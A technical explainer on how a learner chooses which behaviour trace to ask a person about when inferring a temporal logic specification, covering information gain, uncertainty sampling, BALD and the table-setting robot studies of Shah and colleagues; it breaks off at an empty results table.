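# Choosing which trace to ask about when learning a temporal logic specification from a person

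## Traces, temporal logic formulas and the question put to a person

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how events follow one another in time, such as that a robot eventually delivers its parcel or that it never enters a certain room. Engineers use temporal logic formulas as specifications, exact statements of how a system should behave, when they verify software, monitor running systems or plan a robot's actions. Writing a correct formula is difficult, especially for people with no training in logic. A computer program, called the learner, can instead find the formula by asking a person questions. The learner starts with many candidate formulas, any of which might be the target, the formula that states what the person wants. It shows the person one behaviour at a time, asks whether that behaviour is acceptable, and drops the candidates that are inconsistent with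 the answer. Each answer takes the person time and attention, so it matters which behaviours the learner shows.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a service robot that picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants every pickup to lead to a later delivery, with no other pickup in between. The formula for this is G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). Someone who knows exactly how the robot should behave may still be unable to write this formula, or to tell whether one proposed by a program is correct. But the same person can watch the robot pick up two objects in a row and see at once that this is wrong.

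### Traces and formulas

A trace records one behaviour as a finite sequence of steps. Each step lists the propositions (statements that are either true or false) that hold at that moment. For example, if c means that a robot charges its battery and d means that it delivers a parcel, then in the trace "c d" the robot charges at the first step and delivers at the second.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from propositions, the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), and a few operators about time. Computer scientists first proposed it for concurrent programs, using traces that never end. A person can watch and judge only behaviours that end, so this section uses LTLf, a version of LTL with the same syntax but finite traces. The definitions below follow De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*.

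| Formula | When it holds at a given step |
|---|---|
| X φ (next) | There is a next step, and φ holds there |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at this step or at some later one |
| G φ (always) | φ holds at this step and at every later one, to the end of the trace |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at this step or at some later one, and φ holds at every step before that |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. The operator "until" causes the most trouble. The formula "φ until ψ" requires ψ to hold at some step, so a trace fails if φ holds throughout but ψ never does. If ψ holds at the first step, φ need not hold at all.

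Some familiar formulas also change meaning when traces are finite. Over infinite traces, G F d means that the robot delivers infinitely often. Over a finite trace, it requires a delivery at or after every step, including the last, so it means only that the trace ends with a delivery. De Giacomo and Vardi note that F G d means the same thing over finite traces. Two formulas are equivalent if the same traces satisfy both, so no trace that a learner could show would distinguish them.

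Signal temporal logic (STL) is for quantities that true-or-false propositions describe badly, such as speed or temperature. Its traces are signals, which are real-valued quantities over time. *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) describes STL as an extension of LTL that adds numerical conditions, time bounds on the operators, and a measure of how far a signal is from satisfying or violating a formula. A typical STL formula, in words, is "x stays above 2 at every moment from now until 5 time units from now". The learner has to find the numbers 2 and 5 as well as the structure of the formula.

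### Why a demonstration is not enough

Suppose the person has given the charging and delivering robot one demonstration, "c d". Five of the learner's formulas fit it.

| Candidate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | F d | The robot delivers at some point |
| B | F c | The robot charges at some point |
| C | F c ∧ F d | The robot does both, in any order |
| D | F(c ∧ F d) | The robot charges at some point and delivers then or later |
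| E | (¬d U c) ∧ F d | The robot makes no delivery before its first charge, and it does deliver |

More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because a person who always charges the robot first, whether from habit or because it matters, produces traces that satisfy all five formulas.

The problem is general. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that the formula "true", which every trace satisfies, fits any collection of acceptable traces. They also cite a 1967 result by Gold that LTLf formulas cannot be identified exactly from acceptable examples alone, even in the limit of ever more examples. Their remedy is to prefer tight formulas. Among the formulas up to a chosen size that fit the examples, their algorithms look for one whose set of satisfying traces is minimal, meaning that no other such formula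 is satisfied by only a strict subset of those traces. The size limit is necessary because without it the tightest formula would admit only the given examples.

Of the five candidates, this preference selects E, because every trace that satisfies E also satisfies the other four. But E may be the wrong choice. If the person cares only about delivery and happened to charge the robot first, a robot that follows E will leave a parcel waiting while it recharges a battery that already has enough charge. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, cite this risk of over-constrained behaviour as a reason to let the robot ask questions after watching demonstrations.

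Examples of unacceptable behaviour would rule out some candidate formulas, but Roy and colleagues observe that they are hard to get in safety-critical settings, where collecting them might mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. Asking about a simulated trace avoids this problem because the person can reject a behaviour that nobody has carried out.

The record of a demonstration may also be wrong. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) handle sensor faults and lost data by surrounding each observed trace with a group of possible true traces. They form the group using Hamming distance, the number of entries on which two records differ, and require only that at least one trace in it be consistent with the learned formula. In the robot example, if the sensor might have registered c by mistake, the robot may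 have done nothing and then delivered, so even G ¬c, "never charge", would be a possible target.

### Membership queries and the version space

The question "is this trace acceptable?" is a membership query, a name that became standard after Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). It asks whether one item belongs to the unknown set, and the answer, or label, is a single bit. Angluin also studied the equivalence query, which asks whether a complete hypothesis is correct. If it is not, the reply must include a counterexample, here a trace on which the hypothesis and the target disagree. She thought it might be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer equivalence queries correctly, but asking an expert to classify cases seemed reasonable. Roy and Huang avoid equivalence queries for much the same reason. Membership queries can be hard to construct, however. In Angluin's medical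 imaging example, a program may select the features to ask about but be unable to produce a realistic X-ray that has them.

The candidates that agree with every label so far form the version space. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) described the idea for a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy. Each new example eliminates the rules that conflict with it, and the learner never has to backtrack. For the robot, the version space after the demonstration contains candidates A to E, and the labels are as follows.

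| Trace | A | B | C | D | E | Left after "yes" | Left after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | yes | no | no | no | no | A | B, C, D, E |
| c | no | yes | no | no | no | B | A, C, D, E |
| d c | yes | yes | yes | no | no | A, B, C | D, E |
| d c d | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | A, B, C, D | E |
| c d | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | A, B, C, D, E | none |

Most of the entries follow directly from the formulas, but D and E on "d c d" take a little more care. D holds because the robot charges at the second step and delivers at the third, and D allows the earlier delivery. E fails because ¬d U c requires a charge with no delivery before it, and the robot delivers at the first step, before its only charge at the second.

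Asking about "c d" removes no candidates, because all five predict "yes". Asking about "d c" leaves two or three candidates, depending on the answer. The remaining traces are riskier, because the learner may finish in one question but may also be left with four candidates. No other trace would be better, because any other sequence of charging and delivering has the same labels as one of the five rows, and a trace in which the robot does neither satisfies no candidate.

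Equivalent formulas have identical columns in such a table, however many rows it has, so the learner needs to keep only one of them. Roy and Huang extend this to formulas that are equivalent relative to an environment, meaning that they differ only on traces that cannot occur there. Suppose the robot always starts with an empty battery and cannot deliver until it has charged. The traces "d", "d c" and "d c d" are then impossible, and A, C, D and E agree on all the remaining traces. The learner can finish with a single question about "c", which separates B from the other four. This result holds only for that environment, and the difference between A and E would matter again if the robot could start with a charged battery.

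### Belief, entropy and the number of questions

A version space treats all its members alike. A learner can also hold a belief, which is a probability distribution over the candidates, and update it by Bayes' rule. After each label, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that label if the candidate were the target, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the person never makes a mistake, the multiplier is one or zero, so candidates that conflict with the label drop out and the others keep their relative probabilities.

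Shah and colleagues use such a belief for a robot that sets a dinner table. One of their small examples has two candidate formulas. The first, with probability 0.7, says that the robot must never place the fork and must eventually place the bowl. The second, with probability 0.3, adds that the robot must not place the bowl until the plate is down. Their framework treats a demonstration as a trace labelled "acceptable", which can shift the belief even when it rules out neither formula. If the trace satisfies both formulas, the probability of the more restrictive one relative to the other doubles for every extra clause joined with "and".

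If the robot's five candidates started with equal probabilities, that rule would give 2/7 of the belief to each of C and E, which have two clauses, and 1/7 to each of A, B and D. Clause count is a rough measure of restrictiveness. D is stricter than C but gets half as much belief because it counts as one clause. D also lies outside the template of formulas for which Shah and colleagues devised the rule. Giving each candidate one fifth of the belief is a simpler starting point.

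Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief. In bits, it is H = −Σ P(φ) log₂ P(φ), summed over the candidates. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the belief, and log₂ n when n candidates share it equally. The two table-setting formulas, at 0.7 and 0.3, have an entropy of 0.88 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit they would have at 0.5 each. Five equally likely candidates have log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so identifying the target takes, on average, at least as many questions as there are bits of entropy in the starting belief.

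For the robot, the best plan begins with "d c":

- If the answer is "no", D and E remain. The learner asks about "d c d", and "yes" means D while "no" means E.
- If the answer is "yes", A, B and C remain. The learner asks about "d", and "yes" means A. After "no" it asks about "c", and "yes" means B while "no" means C.

Targets A, D and E take two questions each, and B and C take three. The average is 2.4 questions, slightly above the entropy of 2.32 bits. The gap is unavoidable because five outcomes do not divide evenly into halves. A learner that asked about "d", "c", "d c" and "d c d" in table order until one candidate was left would need one, two, three, four and four questions for the five targets, an average of 2.8.

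With five candidates, then, a poor order adds less than half a question. The order matters more as the number of candidates grows, and Roy and Huang's experiments involved up to 5.1 million. If every answer halved such a set, about 22 questions would reduce it to a single formula, while a learner that removed one candidate per answer would never finish in practice. Halving is not always possible, however. Angluin gives the example of a hypothesis space in which each candidate contains exactly one binary string of length n. The answer to any membership query is then "no" under all candidates but one, so the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case. For n = 10, that is 1,023 questions to resolve 10 bits of entropy, and no rule for choosing among the strings would improve on that worst case. What a rule can achieve depends on how the available traces divide the candidates. The selection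 problem is therefore to choose the next trace, given the remaining candidates and the traces that the learner can show.

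## Expected information gain of a yes-or-no label

A learner that has a probability distribution over candidate formulas can compare traces by how much it expects their labels to reduce its uncertainty. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, introduced such a measure for scientific experiments, derived from Shannon's work on entropy. The value of an experiment is the expected reduction in the entropy of the scientist's probability distribution over some unknown quantity. Here the unknown quantity is the target formula, and the experiment is showing the person one trace.

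For a trace w, the expected information gain is

EIG(w) = H − [P(yes) · H_yes + P(no) · H_no]

where H is the entropy of the current belief, and H_yes and H_no are the entropies that the belief would have after each label. The learner cannot know the label in advance, so it weights the two outcomes by their probabilities under its own belief. It asks about the trace with the largest gain, updates the belief, and repeats the calculation for the next question. Statisticians now use this objective widely to design experiments, according to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026).

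Suppose that, in the example of the charging and delivering robot, the person has given several demonstrations and charged the robot first every time. This would be a coincidence if only delivery mattered, so the learner no longer considers the formulas equally likely and puts most of its belief on the stricter ones.

| Candidate | Meaning | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | The robot delivers at some point | 0.05 |
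| B | The robot charges at some point | 0.05 |
| C | The robot does both, in any order | 0.10 |
| D | The robot charges at some point and delivers then or later | 0.30 |
| E | The robot makes no delivery before its first charge, and it does deliver | 0.50 |

The entropy of this belief is 1.785 bits, down from 2.32 bits when all five candidates were equally likely. The trace "d c" satisfies A, B and C, so the probability of a "yes" under this belief is 0.20. After "yes", those three candidates would have probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, and the entropy would be 1.5 bits. After "no", D and E would have probabilities 0.375 and 0.625, and the entropy would be 0.954 bits. The expected entropy is therefore 0.20 × 1.5 + 0.80 × 0.954 = 1.063 bits, and the expected information gain is 1.785 − 1.063 = 0.722 bits.

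The gain is an average over labels, and a single label can leave the learner less certain than before. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, notes that the expected gain is never negative but the gain from a single result can be. Suppose the learner had assigned probability 0.90 to E and 0.025 to each of the other four formulas, an entropy of 0.67 bits. If it asked about "d c d" and the person unexpectedly answered "yes", E would be ruled out and four equally likely candidates would remain, with an entropy of 2 bits. The learner would be less certain, but it would no longer favor a wrong formula.

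### Why only the acceptance probability matters

If the person never makes a mistake, the label is "yes" with probability p, where p is the acceptance probability p(w), the total belief in the candidates that w satisfies. The gain then simplifies as follows.

1. After "yes", the candidates that w violates drop out, and the probability P(φ) of each remaining candidate becomes P(φ)/p.
2. Hence p · H_yes = −Σ P(φ) log₂(P(φ)/p) = −Σ P(φ) log₂ P(φ) + p log₂ p, summed over the candidates that w satisfies.
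3. In the same way, (1 − p) · H_no = −Σ P(φ) log₂ P(φ) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), summed over the candidates that w violates.
4. The two sums together make up the current entropy H, so the expected entropy after the label is H + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).
5. Subtracting this from H gives EIG(w) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The last expression is h(p), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, because the label is already certain, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. The curve is flat near the top, so a trace with p = 0.4 still gives 0.97 bits. A learner therefore loses little information if it cannot find a trace that divides its belief exactly in half.

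The expected gain also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old belief to the new one, which measures how much each label changes the belief. An error-free "yes" multiplies every surviving probability by 1/p, so the divergence is log₂(1/p). For "d c", a "yes" would be worth 2.32 bits and a "no" only 0.32 bits, but "no" is four times as likely, so the weighted average is again 0.72 bits. Cui and Niekum use this form in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* for a robot that asks people to criticise its movements, and they explain why the weights are necessary. If the robot is 99% sure that an action is good, hearing that it is bad would change its belief greatly, but that answer is very unlikely.

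Applying h(p) to all the traces gives the following gains.

| Trace | Candidates it satisfies | p | Gain in bits | Candidates left after "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | A | 0.05 | 0.29 | 1 / 4 |
| c | B | 0.05 | 0.29 | 1 / 4 |
| d c | A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.72 | 3 / 2 |
| d c d | A, B, C, D | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4 / 1 |
| c d | all five | 1.00 | 0 | 5 / 0 |

The best question is "d c d", whose label is also the hardest to predict. With error-free labels, the trace with the largest expected information gain is always the one with p closest to 0.5, which is the trace that uncertainty sampling selects. Shah and colleagues' table-setting robot chooses its questions by uncertainty sampling.

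The result also makes the gain easy to compute for any one trace, because the learner only has to add up the probabilities of the candidates that the trace satisfies. The gain is harder to compute for many other experiments. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) explain that when the possible outcomes are numerous or continuous, estimating the gain usually requires a second round of estimation for every simulated outcome. They add that this is much less of a problem when there are only a few possible outcomes, since a program can go through them one by one. This applies to a membership query, which has only two.

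### Average case and worst case

A learner that only counted candidates would choose "d c", which divides them three to two, over "d c d", which divides them four to one. Roy and Huang tested a rule of this type, which they call "split". If N candidates remain and a trace satisfies n of them, the imbalance is |2n − N|, which is 1 for "d c" and 3 for "d c d". The learner prioritizes comparisons whose distinguishing trace has a low imbalance. They favor balance because a more balanced trace guarantees more eliminations whichever label the person gives.

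The two rules agree when all candidates are equally likely, because the acceptance probability is then n/N, and h(n/N) is largest when the candidates divide most evenly. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) makes the same connection for continuous sets of hypotheses, where the logarithm of the version space's volume equals the entropy of the belief if the prior is uniform and labels are error-free. When some candidates are more likely than others, the rules can choose different first questions, which lead to different plans.

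If the learner starts with "d c", it can continue with the plan described earlier for five equally likely candidates. If it starts with "d c d", a "no" identifies E. After a "yes", it asks about "d c", then "d", then "c", and stops as soon as one candidate remains.

| Target | Belief | Questions, starting with "d c" | Questions, starting with "d c d" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0.05 | 3 | 4 |
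| C | 0.10 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| Average, weighted by belief | | 2.15 | 1.85 |
| Worst case | | 3 | 4 |

Starting with "d c d" saves 0.3 questions on average and comes close to the lower limit of 1.785 set by the entropy, because it finds the most probable target quickly, though it takes longer to find the improbable ones. Starting with "d c" guarantees that the person answers at most three questions.

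Which of these matters more depends partly on how reliable the learner's belief is. Suppose the person always charges the robot first out of habit, and the five targets are equally common among people who do so. The plan that starts with "d c d" would then average 2.8 questions and the other plan 2.4, so the learner would have done better to ignore its belief and count candidates. Rainforth and colleagues warn more generally that the method works only as well as its model matches the process that produces the data, and that simpler heuristics can be better when nobody can build an accurate model. For a learner of temporal logic formulas, the model includes the candidates' initial probabilities, which often come from a rough rule such as counting clauses.

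### When the label may be wrong

People sometimes mislabel behaviours, and a wrong label still changes the belief. Let e be the label error rate, the probability that the person's label is wrong. The Bayesian update uses a multiplier of e instead of zero for a candidate that conflicts with the label, and 1 − e instead of one for a candidate that agrees with it. If e is 0.10 and the person answers "no" to "d c d", the belief in E rises from 0.50 to 0.90 instead of to 1.

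There are two ways to get a "yes". The trace may satisfy the target and the person judges it correctly, or it may violate the target and the person makes a mistake. The probability of "yes" is therefore q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and the expected information gain becomes

EIG(w) = h(q) − h(e)

The first term is the learner's total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the target were known, because the person might mislabel the trace. Subtracting the second from the first gives the information the label is expected to provide about the target.

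With e = 0.10, h(e) is 0.47 bits. For "d c", q is 0.26 and the gain is 0.83 − 0.47 = 0.36 bits. For "d c d", q is 0.50 and the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The errors roughly halve the gain from both traces, but "d c d" is still better. A uniform error rate below one half can never change the order of the traces, because it moves every q towards one half by the same factor, q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), and the learner subtracts the same h(e) from every h(q). Uncertainty sampling therefore still chooses the trace with the highest gain.

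This no longer holds when some traces are harder to judge than others. The trace "d c d" is longer than "d c", and the person has to notice that the first delivery came before the only charge. Suppose the person misjudges "d c d" 25% of the time but "d c" only 5% of the time.

| Errors | Gain of "d c" | Gain of "d c d" | Larger gain | Uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1.00 | d c d | d c d |
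| 10% on both traces | 0.36 | 0.53 | d c d | d c d |
| 5% on "d c", 25% on "d c d" | 0.49 | 0.19 | d c | d c d |

In the last row, the expected information gain of "d c" is more than twice that of "d c d". Uncertainty sampling still selects "d c d", because its probability of "yes" is 0.50, compared with 0.23 for "d c". With a 5% error rate on "d c", that trace becomes the more informative one once the error rate on "d c d" exceeds about 11%. If a trace is so confusing that the person can only guess, its label is completely unpredictable and carries no information. Uncertainty sampling would rank that trace first, even if all the learner's candidates agreed about it.

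Houlsby and colleagues describe this problem for machine learning in general. They start from Lindley's definition and rearrange it into

H[label] − average over candidates of H[label, if that candidate is the target]

The expected information gain is the mutual information between the label and the target, and h(q) − h(e) is the special case for a yes-or-no label with one error rate per trace. A trace scores highly if its label is uncertain overall but can be predicted confidently from any one candidate. This happens when the candidates disagree about the label, so the method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). BALD also saves computation because it needs only the current belief, while applying the original definition to 1,000 traces would require calculating 2,000 updated beliefs, one for each combination of trace and label.

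The second term is an average because the chance of a mistake may depend on which candidate is the target. For instance, a person might overlook one violation in five but never reject an acceptable trace. The most informative trace would then have an acceptance probability p of about 0.56 instead of 0.50, although choosing a trace with p = 0.50 would lose less than 0.01 bits. Differences in difficulty between traces matter more.

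Houlsby and colleagues used binary classifiers to compare BALD with eight other methods, including a form of uncertainty sampling that drops the second term. Uncertainty sampling performed poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the boundary between the classes, as the analysis predicts. It matched BALD on an artificial dataset without noise and on many of the real datasets, which the researchers took as a sign that those real datasets contained little noise. The experiments support the formula, but their labels came from existing datasets, not from a person judging traces. How much BALD would gain over uncertainty sampling for temporal logic depends on how unevenly people misjudge traces, which would have to be measured separately.

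BALD also needs an estimate of each trace's error rate, and a bad estimate can make it choose a less informative trace. If the learner assumed the 25% rate for "d c d" but the person actually misjudged both traces only 5% of the time, it would choose "d c" for 0.49 bits when "d c d" would have given 0.71. Without evidence that some traces are harder to judge, a uniform error rate is a reasonable assumption, and BALD then chooses the same trace as uncertainty sampling. Neither method corrects a wrong label after the person gives it, which is a separate task. The calculation also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a better sequence of questions.

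### Information about what?

Lindley described the purpose of his experiments as gaining knowledge about the world rather than reaching decisions, so his measure treats all distinctions between candidates alike, whether or not they affect what the robot will do. *Optimal experimental design* recounts a later justification by Bernardo, in which the learner reports a probability distribution and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The expected improvement in that score equals the expected information gain. This justifies the measure for a learner whose task is to report accurate probabilities, but a robot that has to deliver parcels may need a different measure.

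A large fall in entropy need not bring a large improvement in behaviour, as a small example from Cui and Niekum shows. In a single illustrative run, their robot learned which squares of a 5 × 5 grid were valuable by asking about the actions with the highest expected information gain. Between the first and second questions, the entropy of its belief fell from 231.6 to 159.9, but its policy loss, a measure of how far its behaviour fell short, fell only from 32% to 28%. Between the third and fourth, entropy fell only from 151.7 to 150.4, but the loss fell from 24% to zero.

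One remedy is to measure information only about the quantity of interest. Rainforth and colleagues note that the gain can be defined for almost any such quantity, and Houlsby and colleagues adapt BALD to ignore irrelevant details. Suppose the only practical issue is whether the robot has to deliver at all. Every candidate except B requires a delivery, so the issue is whether B is the target. With error-free labels, asking about "c" settles this and provides 0.29 bits about it, whereas "d c d", the best question about the whole formula, provides only 0.05 bits.

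Some papers on temporal logic use the term "information gain" for a different quantity. In *Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge*, Xu, Ornik and colleagues (2018) start with a probability distribution over traces that represents what people expect a system to do. The information gain of a formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and the one updated with the formula and the data, divided by the length of the traces. In their weather example, two formulas fit a series of recent days, but "whenever it is sunny, the next day will be rainy" has the higher information gain because it departs further from the historical pattern.

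Xu and Topcu (2019), in *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler version, −log P(φ)/L, where P(φ) is the prior probability that a trace of length L satisfies the formula. For a given length, a formula scores higher the more it rules out, and a formula that every trace satisfies scores zero. Suppose traces have three steps, and at each step the robot is equally likely to charge or deliver. Seven of the eight possible traces satisfy A and three satisfy E, so in base 2 the scores are 0.06 bits per step for A and 0.47 for E. Choosing the highest-scoring of the five candidates would select E, as the preference for tight formulas did, without asking the person anything. Lindley's measure ranks traces instead of formulas, by how much their labels should reveal about the target.

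## Uncertainty sampling with a robot that learns to set a table

Uncertainty sampling requires a belief over formulas and a way to show the person the chosen trace. Shah and colleagues built a table-setting robot that has both. After a person demonstrates the task, the robot sets the table in the way it finds hardest to classify as acceptable or unacceptable, and the person says which it is. In 2020, the researchers believed theirs was the first system to combine demonstrations with such assessments for tasks that depend on the order of events as well as the final arrangement.

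### The candidate formulas

Every candidate is a list of clauses joined by "and". In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) chose clauses that together describe many multi-step tasks.

| Kind of clause | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Global | G ¬fork | The robot never places the fork |
| Eventual | F bowl | The robot places the bowl at some point |
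| Order | ¬bowl U plate | The robot does not place the bowl until it has placed the plate |

An eventual or order clause can also have a condition, for example that the robot has to place the bowl only if the menu includes soup. The learner has to find which clauses belong in the formula. That is much easier than searching all of LTL, but with one thing to avoid, eight objects to place and ordering rules that form separate sequences, there are still about 200 million candidates. The template also cannot express some useful specifications, such as the delivery robot's rule that every pickup must lead to a delivery before the next pickup. Roy and Huang's more recent learner can express that rule.

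Some formulas in the template have different clauses but are equivalent. For example, the clause "¬bowl U plate" already requires the robot to place the plate at some point, so adding "F plate" to a formula with that clause does not change the formula's meaning.

### How labels change the belief

In the 2019 experiments, the learner started with a probability of 0.8 that each possible global or eventual clause was in the formula. It then updated these probabilities by the size principle, which says that when several hypotheses fit an example, the more restrictive ones should become more probable. The stricter formulas became more probable in this way when the person always charged the delivery robot first.

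An exact calculation would require knowing how many traces satisfy each formula and how people choose among them. Shah and colleagues instead assume that, for a formula with N clauses, all 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses are equally likely. Only one combination satisfies the formula, so an acceptable trace that satisfies the formula multiplies the formula's probability by 2ᴺ. The other 2ᴺ − 1 combinations violate it, so an unacceptable trace that violates the formula multiplies the formula's probability by 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1).

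| Clauses in the formula | Multiplier after "acceptable" | Multiplier after "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 256 | 1.004 |

An acceptable trace therefore shifts belief strongly towards long formulas, while an unacceptable one shifts it slightly towards short ones. If a formula conflicts with a label, its probability is multiplied by a very small number instead of zero, so later evidence can still raise it.

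Counting clauses can treat equivalent formulas differently. Adding "F plate" to a formula that contains "¬bowl U plate" doesn't change which traces satisfy it, but it doubles the formula's multiplier after every acceptable trace. The longer version therefore gains belief over the shorter one, though no evidence could distinguish them.

The 2019 paper also describes an alternative that ignores the number of clauses and gives the same multiplier to every formula that agrees with a label. In a simulated task with four places to visit in a fixed order, the clause-counting version was better at finding the complete formula. The alternative left too much probability on simple formulas that fitted every demonstration but ruled out little.

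Because there are so many candidates, the program estimates their probabilities with Markov chain Monte Carlo instead of calculating each one. At each step, it proposes a new formula and either moves to it or stays at the current one, depending partly on the ratio of their probabilities. Calculating this ratio doesn't require adding up the probabilities of all the candidates. The share of steps the program spends on a formula approximates its probability.

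Shah and colleagues used 10,000 samples in their 2019 experiments. On a desktop computer, inference for two of their simulated tasks took an average of 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. At that speed, a robot that updated its belief after every answer would keep the person waiting several minutes between questions.

### Choosing and performing a query

The robot plans with a method from Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*. An execution either satisfies a single formula or does not, but there are several reasonable ways to satisfy a belief over many formulas. The paper defines four:

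- **Most likely:** satisfy the most probable formula.
- **Maximum coverage:** satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret:** satisfy formulas with as much total probability as possible.
- **Chance constrained:** consider only the most probable formulas, adding them until the probability of having left out the target is below a chosen limit.

The table-setting robot uses the minimum regret criterion. Its reward for an execution adds the probability of each formula the execution satisfies and subtracts the probability of each formula it violates. If the satisfied formulas have total probability p, the reward is R = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the acceptance probability is p = 0.5(1 + R). The robot maximizes R when it wants to set the table well, but when choosing a question it looks for the outcome with R closest to zero, where p is closest to 0.5.

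To calculate R, the program tracks all the candidate formulas at once. After each action, it rewrites every formula to state what must still happen, a technique called formula progression. Each combination of rewritten formulas is one state of a single state machine.

The two earlier table-setting formulas illustrate this. The loose formula, with probability 0.7, forbids the fork and requires the bowl. The strict formula, with probability 0.3, also requires the plate before the bowl, so every execution that satisfies it also satisfies the loose one. Shah and colleagues state this implication backwards, although they correctly describe the strict formula as more restrictive.

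If the robot places the plate first, it has met the ordering rule, and both formulas reduce to "no fork, and eventually a bowl". If it places the bowl first, the strict formula becomes false and the loose one reduces to "no fork". The resulting machine has five states, compared with 12 if the program listed every combination of the two formulas' separate states. Three of the five are terminal, which means that every formula has become true or false or has reduced to a prohibition.

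| Execution | Strict formula | Loose formula | R | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places the fork | false | false | −1 | 0 |
| Places only the bowl | false | no fork from now on | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Places the plate, then the bowl | no fork from now on | no fork from now on | 1 | 1 |

The robot chooses the second execution because its reward, 0.4, is closest to zero. The target is the loose formula if the person accepts a table with only a bowl, and the strict formula if they reject it.

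The robot still has to find actions that lead to the chosen state. The program temporarily replaces the rewards with 1 for that state, 0 for states on the way to it and −1 for all others. It then uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to find a policy that collects the highest reward. Because the program plans with the robot's own actions, it selects only traces the robot can perform.

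But considering only terminal states rules out some useful questions. Suppose two candidates differ only in whether the robot must place a knife. A table without a knife would distinguish them, but "eventually a knife" never becomes false while the robot could still add one, so that execution never reaches a terminal state and the rule cannot select it. The robot can place an object to find out whether it is allowed, but it has to learn from a demonstration whether the object is required.

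### Results with simulated teachers

Shah and colleagues tested the system on a simulated agent that could visit up to five waypoints and had up to five threats to avoid. In each run, they drew a target formula at random from their prior and gave the learner two demonstrations that satisfied it. They then compared three protocols with the same total number of executions:

- **Active:** the learner asked about executions chosen by uncertainty sampling.
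- **Random:** the learner asked about executions made up of random actions.
- **Batch:** the learner received more demonstrations instead of asking questions.

They ran the experiment 200 times for each number of queries from one to six, and measured the entropy of the final belief and its similarity to the target. The similarity between two formulas is the number of clauses they share divided by the number that appear in either. The researchers averaged this similarity over the learner's belief.

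Entropy fell more slowly under Random than under Active or Batch. Active and Batch ended with similar entropy, so their learners were about equally confident, but the Batch learner was wrong more often. Active had the highest median similarity to the target, and its lead grew with the number of executions.

This is possible because entropy measures only how concentrated a belief is, and a belief can be concentrated on the wrong formula. Suppose the loose formula is the target, the learner starts with equal belief in both, and the person always places the plate first out of habit. Each demonstration doubles the odds of the strict formula, because it has one more clause. After five demonstrations, the odds are 32 to 1 in its favor. Entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.20, but similarity to the target has also fallen, from 0.83 to 0.68. If, after two demonstrations, the learner had instead asked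 about a table with only a bowl, the answer would have ruled out the strict formula. Shah and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results: repeated identical demonstrations lead the learner to an over-constrained formula.

The same problem appeared in the 2019 study, which collected 71 real demonstrations of table setting. Under one of the two priors the researchers tried, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations wrongly required the fork to be placed before the spoon. People had followed that order in 67 of them.

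The simulations provide good evidence that some well-chosen questions are more useful than further demonstrations from a simulated teacher. Shah reports in *Training Autonomous Agents Like Apprentices* that the active learner identified the target with near certainty after eight executions, while a learner with only demonstrations had difficulty matching this even with 50. The simulations are weaker evidence for uncertainty sampling over other ways of choosing questions. Random actions often produce executions that nearly every candidate rejects, so the Random protocol is easy to beat. An earlier paper, *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks* (Shah and Shah, 2018), included a stronger alternative that generated queries by modifying the most probable formula. Uncertainty sampling reached lower entropy than this alternative in 200 preliminary trials, but low entropy alone does not show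 that the learner found the right formula.

The simulated conditions also suited the learner. The targets came from its own prior, and the simulated teacher never gave a wrong label.

### Results with people

Shah and colleagues then asked people to teach a real robot. Fifteen participants did so in person, not counting three whose sessions ended early because of a hardware failure. Another 12 took part remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic and gave their demonstrations by commanding the robot over a video link. Each participant gave two demonstrations and answered three queries.

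| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
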